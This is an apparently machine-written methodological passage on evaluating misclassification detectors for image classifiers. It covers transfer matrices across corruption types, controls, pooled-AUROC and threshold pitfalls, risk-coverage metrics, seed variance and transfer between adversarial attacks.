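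A detector's default settings may have been tuned on earlier tests. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the standard parameters of the outlier detector ODIN to avoid tuning it, but noted that its developers had tuned these parameters to detect unfamiliar classes. Thresholds also depend on the data used to choose them. A threshold chosen on noisy images may work badly on blurred ones even if the detector ranks blurred images well, and AUROC does not reveal this because it measures only ranking.

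### Repeating the experiment

Two detectors that differ only in their random seed can perform similarly on noise but differently on blur. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that classifiers and other predictors used in vision, medicine and language could have equivalent scores on ordinary test data but behave differently on stress tests, depending on arbitrary choices such as the seed. A researcher who trains a detector only once could therefore mistake the effect of a lucky seed for generalisation to a new perturbation type. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that including this variation in a statistical comparison of models raises the evidence needed to claim that one is better.

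The repetitions should vary the other random choices too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, because a method can score best through a lucky hyperparameter search. They trained 45,900 networks to do this. One method's accuracy on Colored MNIST had a standard error of 8.5 points.

The cells of the matrix are not independent, because those in the same row share a detector and those in the same column share test images. Treating the 210 off-diagonal cells of a 15-type matrix as separate experiments would therefore make the average look far too precise. Resampling whole source images, together with all their perturbed versions, gives a fairer estimate of the uncertainty due to the choice of images.

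### Reading the transfer matrix

Three numbers summarise a matrix of K types:

- the diagonal mean, D = (1/K) Σ M(i, i)
- the off-diagonal mean, O = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ M(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j
- the gap, G = D − O

The following AUROC values are invented.

| Trained on | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Shot noise | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
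| Blur | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| MSP (no training) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The diagonal mean is (0.90 + 0.91 + 0.89)/3 = 0.90. The six off-diagonal cells sum to 4.22, so their mean is 0.70 and the gap between the two means is 0.20.

The off-diagonal mean combines two very different results. Detectors trained on one kind of noise and tested on the other score 0.88 and 0.87. The remaining four cells pair one kind of noise with blur, and their scores are 0.62, 0.64, 0.60 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.62. MSP averages 0.79 on the same four tests, scoring 0.78 on blur (which is the test set twice), 0.80 on Gaussian noise and 0.79 on shot noise.

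In this example, a learned detector is worth using for noise, even a kind it was not trained on. MSP is much better if the perturbation could come from a different family. Someone who looked only at the same-type scores would have chosen the learned detectors, which scored 0.90 against 0.79 for MSP.

The off-diagonal mean also depends on which perturbation types the researcher includes. Adding a third noise type that behaves like the other two would raise the mean from 0.70 to about 0.75, even though the detectors would be no better on blur. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) makes the same point about classifier benchmarks, where including several related corruptions gives one kind of robustness too much weight. The researcher should therefore report the cross-family mean separately.

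A small gap isn't necessarily good. A detector that guesses has a gap of zero, because its diagonal and off-diagonal means are both 0.5. MSP also has a gap of zero, because it isn't trained on any perturbation type, so its score in each column is the same for every row. The gap can also grow without any score getting worse, for example if better training raised the diagonal to 0.95 and left the other cells unchanged.

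Comparisons within a column are the safest, because every detector is tested on the same images and the same errors. The blur-trained detector scores 0.60 on Gaussian noise and 0.89 on blur, but that gap may partly reflect a difference in how hard the two test sets are, as well as the effect of the unseen type. In the Gaussian noise column, the noise-trained detector scores 0.90 and MSP scores 0.80, so the errors are detectable and 0.60 is a poor result.

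### Controls

That comparison uses two of the three controls a transfer test needs. Comparing the detector with MSP shows whether training it was worthwhile. The MSP score should come from the same classifier and images as the detector's score.

The second control is a detector trained on the target type, whose score is in the diagonal cell of the column. If the blur-trained detector had scored only 0.64 on blur, we could learn little about transfer from the noise-trained detectors' scores of 0.62 and 0.64.

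The third control is a detector trained on all the types together. If it scores 0.87 on blur, a single detector can handle both noise and blur, and the noise-trained detector scored 0.62 because its training set had no blur examples. If the combined detector scored only 0.70, learning some types would be interfering with learning others, and a more varied training set might not be enough to fix the low score on blur. The combined training set should be no larger than the others, or its extra images could explain the improvement.

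As a control, Han and Zhang trained a detector jointly on clean, corrupted and attacked images, and found it only marginally better than detectors trained on attacked images alone. They conclude that the classifier's error patterns under the three conditions overlap considerably.

### Variants of the test

Changing what goes into the training and test sets changes the question.

| Variant | Training images | Test images | Question |
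|---|---|---|---|
| One type at a time | One type | Every type | Which types prepare a detector for which others? |
| Leave one type out | All types but one | The omitted type | Does varied training cover a new type that has relatives in the training set? |
| Leave one family out | All families but one | The omitted family | Does varied training cover a new kind of perturbation? |
| Clean to corrupted | Clean images | Corrupted images | Does the detector need perturbed images in training? |
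| Corruption to attack | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Does it catch errors that someone caused on purpose? |
| Mild to severe | Low severities | High severities of the same type | Does it still work when the perturbation gets stronger? |

Leaving one type out is usually an easier test than leaving out a whole family. With the 15 standard corruptions, a detector tested on shot noise has still trained on Gaussian and impulse noise. Leaving out the whole noise family leaves 12 training types, none of them classed as noise.

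Training on a similar perturbation does not guarantee that a network will generalise to a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained one classifier on eight kinds of image that included salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise, and another with the two noises swapped. Both networks reached high accuracy on every kind of image they were trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. This was clearly a failure of transfer, because one network could learn many distortions and the omitted noise was learnable.

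A **clean-to-corrupted** design makes every corruption an unseen type. Shin and Kim use this design for CANARY, with clean ImageNet images as the reference and all 75 corrupted versions in ImageNet-C as tests. They add artistic renditions, photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and ObjectNet, an independently collected set of photographs that they hold out as a further test. These images help check whether success on synthetic corruptions extends to other kinds of shift.

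When a detector trained on corruptions is tested on adversarial attacks, it matters which network the attacks were computed on. In the benchmark of Guille-Escuret and colleagues, a PGD attack computed on a ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy from 74.2% to 39.3%, while one computed on a vision transformer reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy only to 68.0%. Either can be a legitimate test, but they produce different numbers of errors, and possibly different kinds, so their results belong in separate columns.

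A **mild-to-severe** test keeps the perturbation type fixed and changes its strength. The reverse direction is also worth testing, because training on severely perturbed images can produce a poor detector. Han and Zhang trained detectors on images attacked with PIFGSM, a relative of FGSM that perturbs patches of pixels, at strengths from ε = 1/255 to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, average balanced accuracy was 74.3% for the detector trained at the weakest setting and 49.7%, about chance, for the one trained at the strongest. Training on stronger speckle noise also lowered the average.

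They suggest that mildly attacked images lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary and so provide more information about it. A shortage of correct predictions under the strongest attack could also contribute. Testing detectors trained at each strength on every strength would help separate the effect of training strength from that of a mismatch between training and test strengths.

### How different the test types must be

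*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), which concerns a monitor for image quality, deliberately uses different degradations in training and testing. This rules out exact repetition, but perturbations with different names and formulas can still alter an image in much the same way, so one left out of training may not be new to a detector.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a measure of similarity based on transfer between classifiers. They train one network with corruption 1, an identical one with corruption 2 and a third without corruption. A network's robustness R to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For each corruption, they calculate the share of the specialist's gain that the other network achieves:

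share on corruption 2 = (R of network 1 − R of the standard network) / (R of network 2 − R of the standard network)

They calculate the share on corruption 1 in the same way and average the two. If the average is negative, they set it to zero. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

A similar calculation works for the invented matrix above, with AUROC in place of robustness and MSP in place of the standard network. On shot noise, the detector trained on Gaussian noise gains 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09 over MSP and the specialist gains 0.12, so the share is 0.75. In the other direction, the share is 0.07/0.10 = 0.70, and the overlap is 0.725. For Gaussian noise and blur, both shares are negative and the overlap is zero. An overlap of zero doesn't show that the transferred detectors are worse than MSP, so the original shares should be reported too. A detector trained on clean errors would be a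 closer counterpart to the standard network than MSP is.

Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap among the noises in ImageNet-C, and substantial overlap between noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture. Corruptions from different standard families can therefore overlap, since pixelation and JPEG compression belong to the digital family. Covering the edge of an image or a square inside it had no overlap with any ImageNet-C corruption. Of the four classifiers they tested that resist ImageNet-C corruptions, three did worse than a standard network on both kinds of covering.

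These overlaps may not hold for misclassification detectors. Learning to rely less on fine texture can make a classifier more robust to both noise and blur, but noise and blur have opposite effects on a detector that relies on high-frequency energy.

### Measuring distance in feature space

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity without training a new network for each corruption. They studied data augmentation, in which a classifier trains on altered copies of its images. They showed that leaving the test benchmark's corruptions out of training, as developers of augmentation methods commonly did, was not enough to keep those corruptions effectively unseen. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such overlays made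 far fewer errors on motion blur, even though its training set did not include that exact corruption. Training on colour changes brought no such gain.

To measure the similarity, they describe an alteration t by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer. If h(x) is the vector of hidden features for image x, then

f(t) = average over images of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

and the distance between two alterations is the ordinary distance between their vectors. Suppose there are only two features. Gaussian noise moves them by (3.0, 1.0) on average, shot noise by (2.8, 1.1) and blur by (−1.0, 2.0). The distance from Gaussian noise to shot noise is 0.22, and to blur it is 4.12. (These numbers are invented, and the real vectors are much longer.)

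An augmentation scheme produces many random alterations, so the researchers sample up to 100,000 of them and take the distance from the corruption to the closest one, which they call the minimal sample distance. They use the closest rather than the average because a few relevant examples can be enough to keep error low. When they trained a classifier on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

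They then compared 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and classification error was above 0.6, so the classifiers tended to make fewer errors when their training had included alterations similar to the corruption. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the average features represent it poorly.

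They next created 30 new corruptions, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and ripples, and built a benchmark from ten that were far from ImageNet-C in feature space. They adjusted the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both benchmarks, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. They made separate selections for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet version is called ImageNet-C-bar.

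| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

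Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. On ImageNet-C it scored as well as AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture. On a new benchmark with different corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half of its own. All the augmentation methods tested did worse on the new benchmark. Five robust models that do not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the augmentation methods probably did not do worse just because the new corruptions were harder.

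The distance measure can miss similarities between corruptions. Blue-noise sampling, one of the ten selected, is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and every augmentation method improved performance on it. With blue-noise sampling and the checkerboard excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Two of the ten corruptions could therefore account for most of the apparent generalisation, even in a benchmark designed for dissimilarity.

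All these results concern classifiers. They suggest, but don't establish, that a misclassification detector will transfer best to perturbations that resemble its training images. A researcher could check this by calculating the distance between each pair of perturbation types and comparing it with the off-diagonal AUROC values. The distances should preferably be calculated from the detector's own features, because these determine which perturbations it treats as similar. If AUROC fell steadily with distance, a high score on a nearby type would be weak evidence about performance on distant ones.

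Mintun and colleagues also recommend splitting the corruption types into validation and test sets that are dissimilar from each other. They consider the four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the standard 15 for this purpose. In a detector study, the type reserved in step 5 should therefore also be dissimilar to the test types.

### Types that the classifier has already seen

Corruptions that are new to the classifier have since become harder to find, because many recent models learn from huge collections of web images that already contain noise, blur and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in one such collection, LAION-400M. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two sets of images differ. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C,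 and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark of six artificial distortions. One of these distortions rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines.

Blur can count as an unseen type in a transfer matrix even if the classifier was trained on blurred photographs, because "unseen" refers to the errors used to train the detector. But the classifier's training affects which errors it makes and how reliable its confidence is, so results may differ from those for a classifier trained only on clean photographs.

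The detector may also have processed perturbed images before it is trained on labelled errors. Han and Zhang start their detectors from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and a network trained on web images has probably processed many blurred pictures. If the detector then transfers well from noise to blur, the pretraining may explain part of the result. Training the same detector from a network that has processed only clean images would help to show how much.

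## How scores and averages can mislead

Each cell of a transfer matrix holds an AUROC computed on images with a single perturbation type. A researcher can also pool all the perturbed images into one test set and compute one AUROC. The pooled AUROC can be very different from every cell it summarises.

### Pooled AUROC

AUROC compares errors with correct predictions in pairs. In a pooled test set, the error may come from a foggy image and the correct prediction from a noisy one. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, studied such cross-group comparisons in risk scores for criminal justice and medicine. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which concerns language models, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

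pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC on same-group pairs) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC on cross-group pairs)

Here the groups are perturbation types, and λ is the share of pairs in which both images have the same type. If K types are equally common and have the same error rate, λ is 1/K. With the 15 standard corruptions, 93% of the pairs would then contain images with different corruptions.

Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that is perfect within every group but poor overall. They number the groups and give each correct prediction in group g a score of 4g and each error a score of 4g + 1. With noise as group 1 and fog as group 2, the scores are:

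| Group | Correct prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 5 |
| Fog | 8 | 9 |

Within both noise and fog, the error scores higher than the correct prediction. The fog error also scores higher than the correct prediction on noise. But the noise error scores 5, while the correct prediction on fog scores 8. If half the predictions in each group are wrong, these four kinds of pair are equally common, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

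For K equally common groups, a random pair comes from the same group with probability 1/K, and the score always orders it correctly. Otherwise it orders the pair correctly only if the error's group has the higher number, which happens half the time. The pooled AUROC is

1/K + ½(1 − 1/K) = 1/2 + 1/(2K)

Suppose a detector perfectly separates correct from incorrect predictions within each corruption, but its scores for different corruptions fall in ranges that don't overlap. If every corruption has the same number of examples and the same error rate, the pooled AUROC is 0.75 for two corruptions, 0.625 for four and 0.53 for fifteen. The score for fifteen is close to chance, even though the detector would make no mistakes with a separate threshold for each corruption.

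Pooling can also inflate the AUROC of a detector that only recognises the perturbation, as in the earlier example of clean and FGSM images. The ResNet-50 that Movahhedrad and colleagues studied misclassified 24.7% of mildly brightened images and 93.0% of images with the most severe impulse noise. On an equal mixture of the two, a detector that only recognised the noise would have a pooled AUROC of 0.85.

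The AUROC on blurred images alone is the right measure of whether a noise-trained detector can find errors under blur. The pooled AUROC also compares scores across perturbation types, which matters to an operator who will apply one threshold to every image. Averages of per-type scores, such as the diagonal and off-diagonal means, leave out those comparisons. They can also hide large differences. In one of Shin and Kim's tests on CIFAR-100-C, MSP averaged 0.79 but scored 0.71 on noise and 0.83 on weather.

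### Rankings that depend on the mix

Which of two detectors looks better can also depend on the proportions of the corruptions. Suppose detector A uses the score above on three groups, and detector B has an AUROC of 0.71 on every mixture. A's AUROC is 1 on each group alone and at least 0.75 on any mixture of two, but only 0.67 on an equal mixture of all three. B is therefore better on that mixture, which testing every group and every pair of groups would not have revealed.

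Movahhedrad and colleagues checked whether this happens to real confidence scores. They applied each of 15 corruptions to 1,000 ImageNet validation images at severities 1, 3 and 5, and ran a frozen ResNet-50 on the resulting 45,000 images. They compared every pair of four scores at each severity, making 18 comparisons. The scores were MSP, entropy, the margin between the two largest logits, and an energy score that combines all the logits.

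They used 316 of the original images to find the winner of each comparison and another 342 to check it. They wrote the AUROC difference between two scores as a function of the mixture proportions and searched for its minimum, because the proportions can vary continuously and they could not test every mixture separately. If the minimum difference is zero or more, no mixture reverses the ranking.

| Grouping | Won in every group on the first images | Certified for every mixture on the second images | Unresolved | Reversed |
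|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen types | 14 of 18 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

An exact search was impractical with 15 corruption types, so the researchers evaluated a grid of mixtures and calculated how much lower the difference could fall between grid points. For three comparisons, that bound was too loose to show whether any mixture reversed the ranking. The reversal occurred at severity 5, where the logit margin outperformed the energy score on every corruption type but did worse by at least 0.05 on one mixture.

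These results are reassuring about mixing the four families, at least for this classifier. They cover new mixtures of known corruptions, and the researchers state that the results do not establish robustness to unseen corruptions. An unseen corruption would add a group whose scores nobody has measured. The results also don't cover learned detectors, since none of the four scores was one.

Reversals were more common in the researchers' language-model data, where 239 comparisons had the same winner on all four tasks and 66 of these reversed under some mixture. Replacing each score with its approximate rank within its task removed all 66 reversals, although many of them also depended on how the researchers judged whether an answer was correct. The ranking step needs no labels, but it needs a sample of scores from each group, so an operator could use it for fog only after collecting unlabelled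 foggy images.

### Threshold shift

A corruption can raise all of a detector's scores without changing their order. AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen on clean images may no longer work. Suppose fog adds 0.30 to every score in this invented example:

| Image | Prediction | Score when clean | Score in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | correct | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | correct | 0.15 | 0.45 |
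| D | wrong | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The AUROC is 1 in both conditions. On the clean images, a threshold of 0.30 rejects only the misclassified image, so the balanced accuracy is 1. In fog, all four scores exceed 0.30, so the detector rejects all four images and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. If fog had lowered every score by 0.30 instead, the detector would have accepted all four, including the misclassified one.

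Raising the threshold to 0.60 solves the problem in fog, but the detector then misses the error on the clean images. No single threshold separates the errors from the correct predictions across all eight images. The best threshold, between 0.35 and 0.40, catches both errors but also rejects two of the six correct predictions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The pooled AUROC is 0.875, so it reflects a shift that the separate AUROCs don't.

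Statistical guarantees for thresholds do not remove this problem. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to choose thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with 95% confidence. With entropy as the score, the system accepted 84.82% of the test images and misclassified 2.05% of those. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and Gogulapati notes that it does not extend to shifted data. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, also use calibration images to set thresholds, in their case on softmax probabilities. They treat their experiment on corrupted images as a stress test and do not claim that the guarantee holds there.

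Researchers can measure this effect in a transfer test by reporting the detector's balanced accuracy on each unseen type at both the threshold chosen in advance and the best threshold for that type. In the fog example these accuracies are 0.5 and 1, so the whole loss is due to the threshold. If both were close to 0.5, changing the threshold would not help. Finding the best threshold requires the test labels, so the second accuracy is useful for diagnosis but does not estimate performance in use.

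### Choosing a threshold for an unforeseen threat

Dang and colleagues tested how to set a threshold without knowing what perturbation will occur. They combined three datasets, two network architectures and four scores, including MSP, to make 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three corruptions (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different sets of images:

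- clean images only
- clean images and the threat in the test
- clean images and the other eight threats
- clean images and all nine threats

They then tested each threshold on separate clean images mixed with the one threat.

At first they set the monitor's threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged predictions that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged). In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting monitor flagged every prediction. This can happen when the classifier gets most of the tuning images wrong. If it gets 80% wrong, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

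They tried two remedies. One was to rebalance the errors and correct predictions before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct predictions, so its g-mean is zero.

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on clean images combined with the threat used in the test. When that threat is not known in advance, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on clean images alone and maximising the g-mean. Adding the eight other threats to the clean images made the g-mean in the test significantly worse and made no significant difference to F1. When the tuning set already contained those eight threats, adding the tested one made no significant difference, probably because its images were too small a part of the set.

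One case illustrates why more varied data did not help. The other threats ranged from imperceptible attacks to images far from the training data, so the scores of both errors and correct predictions varied widely. Maximising F1 then gave a threshold that was too low, and maximising the g-mean gave one that was too high.

The usual rule in the literature is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. This rule scored worse on both balanced measures than choosing the threshold that maximises the g-mean, although it rejected fewer correct predictions.

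These comparisons rank the four strategies over 216 cases, so they show which tended to do better but not by how much. The eight "other" threats also included unfamiliar classes, on which every prediction is wrong. A threshold tuned on several corruptions might work better on a new corruption, and Dang and colleagues suggest testing narrower groups of threats like this.

### Error rates and the risk-coverage curve

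Some papers score detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed AURC as a measure of confidence scores. The system accepts predictions one at a time, starting with the least suspect. Coverage is the share of predictions it has accepted so far, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. AURC is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

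Suppose six predictions, ordered from least to most suspicious, are correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. The selective risk after each is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, and the average of these, the AURC, is 0.19. If the third and fourth predictions have equal scores, breaking the tie arbitrarily could put the correct one first and lower the AURC to 0.13. Jaeger and colleagues found that an existing implementation broke ties arbitrarily, which added considerable noise when many scores were exactly 0 or 1.

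AURC also depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, r. A random ranking has an AURC equal to r on average. Even a perfect ranking, which puts all the errors last, has an AURC above zero because the errors are included as coverage approaches 100%. Geifman and colleagues calculate its AURC as approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Excess AURC subtracts this value from the detector's AURC, so a perfect detector scores zero at any error rate.

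Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different measure, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. AUGRC is therefore the average rate of undetected errors, and it has an exact relationship to AUROC:

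AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · r(1 − r) + ½r²

The table applies these formulas to perfect and random detectors at the lowest and highest error rates in the ResNet-50 study, and at 60%.

| Error rate | Detector | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | perfect | 1 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 24.7% | random | 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.214 | 0.124 |
| 60% | perfect | 1 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.180 |
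| 60% | random | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.300 |
| 93.0% | perfect | 1 | 0.744 | 0 | 0.432 |
| 93.0% | random | 0.5 | 0.930 | 0.186 | 0.465 |

A perfect detector on severe impulse noise has an AURC of 0.744, which looks worse than a random detector on mild brightness changes because it is three times the latter's 0.247. Excess AURC makes perfect detectors comparable across error rates, but not imperfect ones. A random detector scores 0.214, 0.367 and 0.186 at the three error rates, although it is equally uninformative each time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC to study detectors under distribution shift, but also reports the classifier's own performance for this reason.

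AUGRC also depends on the error rate, by design, because it measures the classifier and detector together. At an AUROC of 0.80, AUGRC is 0.068 when the classifier gets 24.7% of images wrong and 0.445 when it gets 93.0% wrong. This makes it useful for estimating how many errors will go undetected, but it does not show whether the detector transfers better to brightness or to impulse noise.

An ensemble of classifiers can have a lower risk-coverage curve than a single network simply because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its detector is no better at finding them. Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC in their medical benchmark to avoid confusing the classifier's accuracy with the detector's performance.

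Within one column of a transfer matrix the classifier and images are fixed, so the error rate is the same for every detector. AUROC and AUGRC then always rank the detectors in the same order. AURC can give a different order because it puts much more weight on confident errors. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, writes AURC as a sum in which an error at position j out of n has the weight

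(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

If a detector ranks 100 predictions from least to most suspect, AURC gives an error in first place about seven times as much weight as one in 50th place, while AUGRC gives it about twice as much.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one system had a more accurate classifier and a higher AUROC than another, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors among its 446 were largely responsible. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Severe corruptions can also make the true label doubtful, so AURC could be especially unreliable on them. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 scores changed on five of six datasets.

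AURC can still be useful for a system that acts only on its most confident predictions, because those need to be right. The malware study used excess AURC because it emphasises errors among confident predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage. For a transfer matrix, AUROC is the safer choice because the error rate changes from column to column. An operator who already knows how many predictions the system must accept can also check the selective risk at that coverage.

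### One detector, three random seeds

A good average can also come from a detector that sometimes fails completely. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a detector on activations from five points inside a frozen ResNet-50. The method treats the activations at each point as a signal and measures its frequencies, its energy at different scales and simple statistics such as the variance. A small recurrent network uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the classifier is wrong.

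On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 across three random seeds. The paper reports a mean of 0.790 and a standard deviation of 0.253, but no run scored near the mean. Two runs worked well, and one did no better than chance. The standard error of the mean is about 0.15, and three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often training fails.

The paper's other experiments all use the seed that scored 0.909. Removing one set of frequency features raised the AUROC to 0.958, while removing the features at different scales lowered it to 0.871. The AUROCs of the two successful seeds differ by 0.053, more than either of these changes, so one run of each version can't show which features help. The versions also trained for different numbers of epochs.

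The MSP baseline is also surprisingly low, with an AUROC of 0.505, close to chance, for a classifier with 94% accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 0.93 on the same dataset in 2016, and Gogulapati measured 0.923 in 2026 for a ResNet-18 with 92.92% accuracy. Arunan J attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of separating errors from correct predictions when both come from the same distribution, but the other two studies tested under that same condition. A fault in the baseline calculation or the failure labels seems more likely, which makes the detector's reported lead over MSP hard to trust.

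The detector's training starts with ordinary errors, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally adds FGSM and PGD attacks. The evaluation uses only ordinary errors on unperturbed images, so it doesn't show how well the detector works on any type of perturbed image, whether or not it trained on that type.

The detector may also have been evaluated on images it was trained on. Arunan J takes the ordinary errors for training from the CIFAR-10 validation set, uses AUROC on a validation set to decide when to stop training, and reports the final results on the validation set. The paper does not describe a split that keeps these images apart. If the same images were used for both training and evaluation, even the two successful runs could partly reflect memorisation.

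Gogulapati's study divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five groups, using one group each to train the classifier, choose its checkpoint, compute reference features, fit the combined scores and set the thresholds. It uses the 10,000 test images only for the final evaluation. But Gogulapati trained the classifier with a single seed and tested only clean images, so the study can't measure variation between seeds or the effect of perturbations.

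In a transfer matrix, a failed training run produces a whole row of scores near 0.5, including the diagonal cell. Averaging these scores with those from successful runs would make a detector that transfers well but trains unreliably look like one that transfers poorly. Reporting every seed separately avoids this. Researchers can also discard runs that fail on held-out images with the training perturbation, if they set the rule in advance and report how many runs failed. An operator could apply the same rule before using the detector. Discarding runs because they did badly on the unseen perturbation would invalidate the test.

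## Transfer between adversarial attacks

A defender usually does not know which adversarial attack they will face. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) points out that a detector designed for one attack assumes this knowledge, sometimes down to the attack's settings. Some attacks are also slow to compute, so researchers often train a detector on a fast one and test it on the rest. This design goes back to at least 2017 and is more common for attacks than for corruptions.

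Most of these detectors predict whether an image is adversarial, not whether the classifier's prediction is wrong, so their scores do not apply to misclassification detection. The experimental design still applies, as does the evidence that transfer depends on which attacks are used to train and test the detector.

Recent papers still train a detector on some attacks and test it on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was trained on two attacks and was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four others. A detector that succeeds on unseen fixed attacks may still fail against an adversary who knows the detector, so *GraphRectify* (2026) tests that case separately.

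### Attacked images and wrong predictions

The two labels differ most when an attack often fails. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019), the EAD attack changed the classifier's answer on only 48% of the CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier got right without an attack.

Suppose a detector recognises attacked images perfectly, and the test contains 100 clean images and their 100 attacked versions, 48 of which are misclassified. The detector catches all 48 errors, but it also rejects the 52 attacked images that were classified correctly, out of 152 correct predictions in total. Its balanced accuracy at finding errors is therefore 0.83. For CW, an attack that succeeded on 94% of the images, the figure is 0.97. On the attacked images alone, the detector is at chance for both attacks because it rejects every image.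 Han and Zhang's attack-trained mentors avoid this problem by learning the failure label z itself.

### A detector attached to the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) published an early transfer matrix for attacks in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a classifier on ordinary images, froze it and attacked every training image, which gave them equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. Their detector is a small convolutional network that takes features from one of the classifier's intermediate layers and estimates the probability that the image was attacked.

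One of their experiments used ten ImageNet classes and three kinds of attack. The fast attack is FGSM, the iterative attack repeats it in smaller steps, and DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. Two of the attacks had two versions, one limiting the change to any single pixel (ℓ∞) and one limiting the overall change (ℓ2). The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

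| Trained on | Fast | Iterative ℓ∞ | Iterative ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative ℓ∞ | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative ℓ2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

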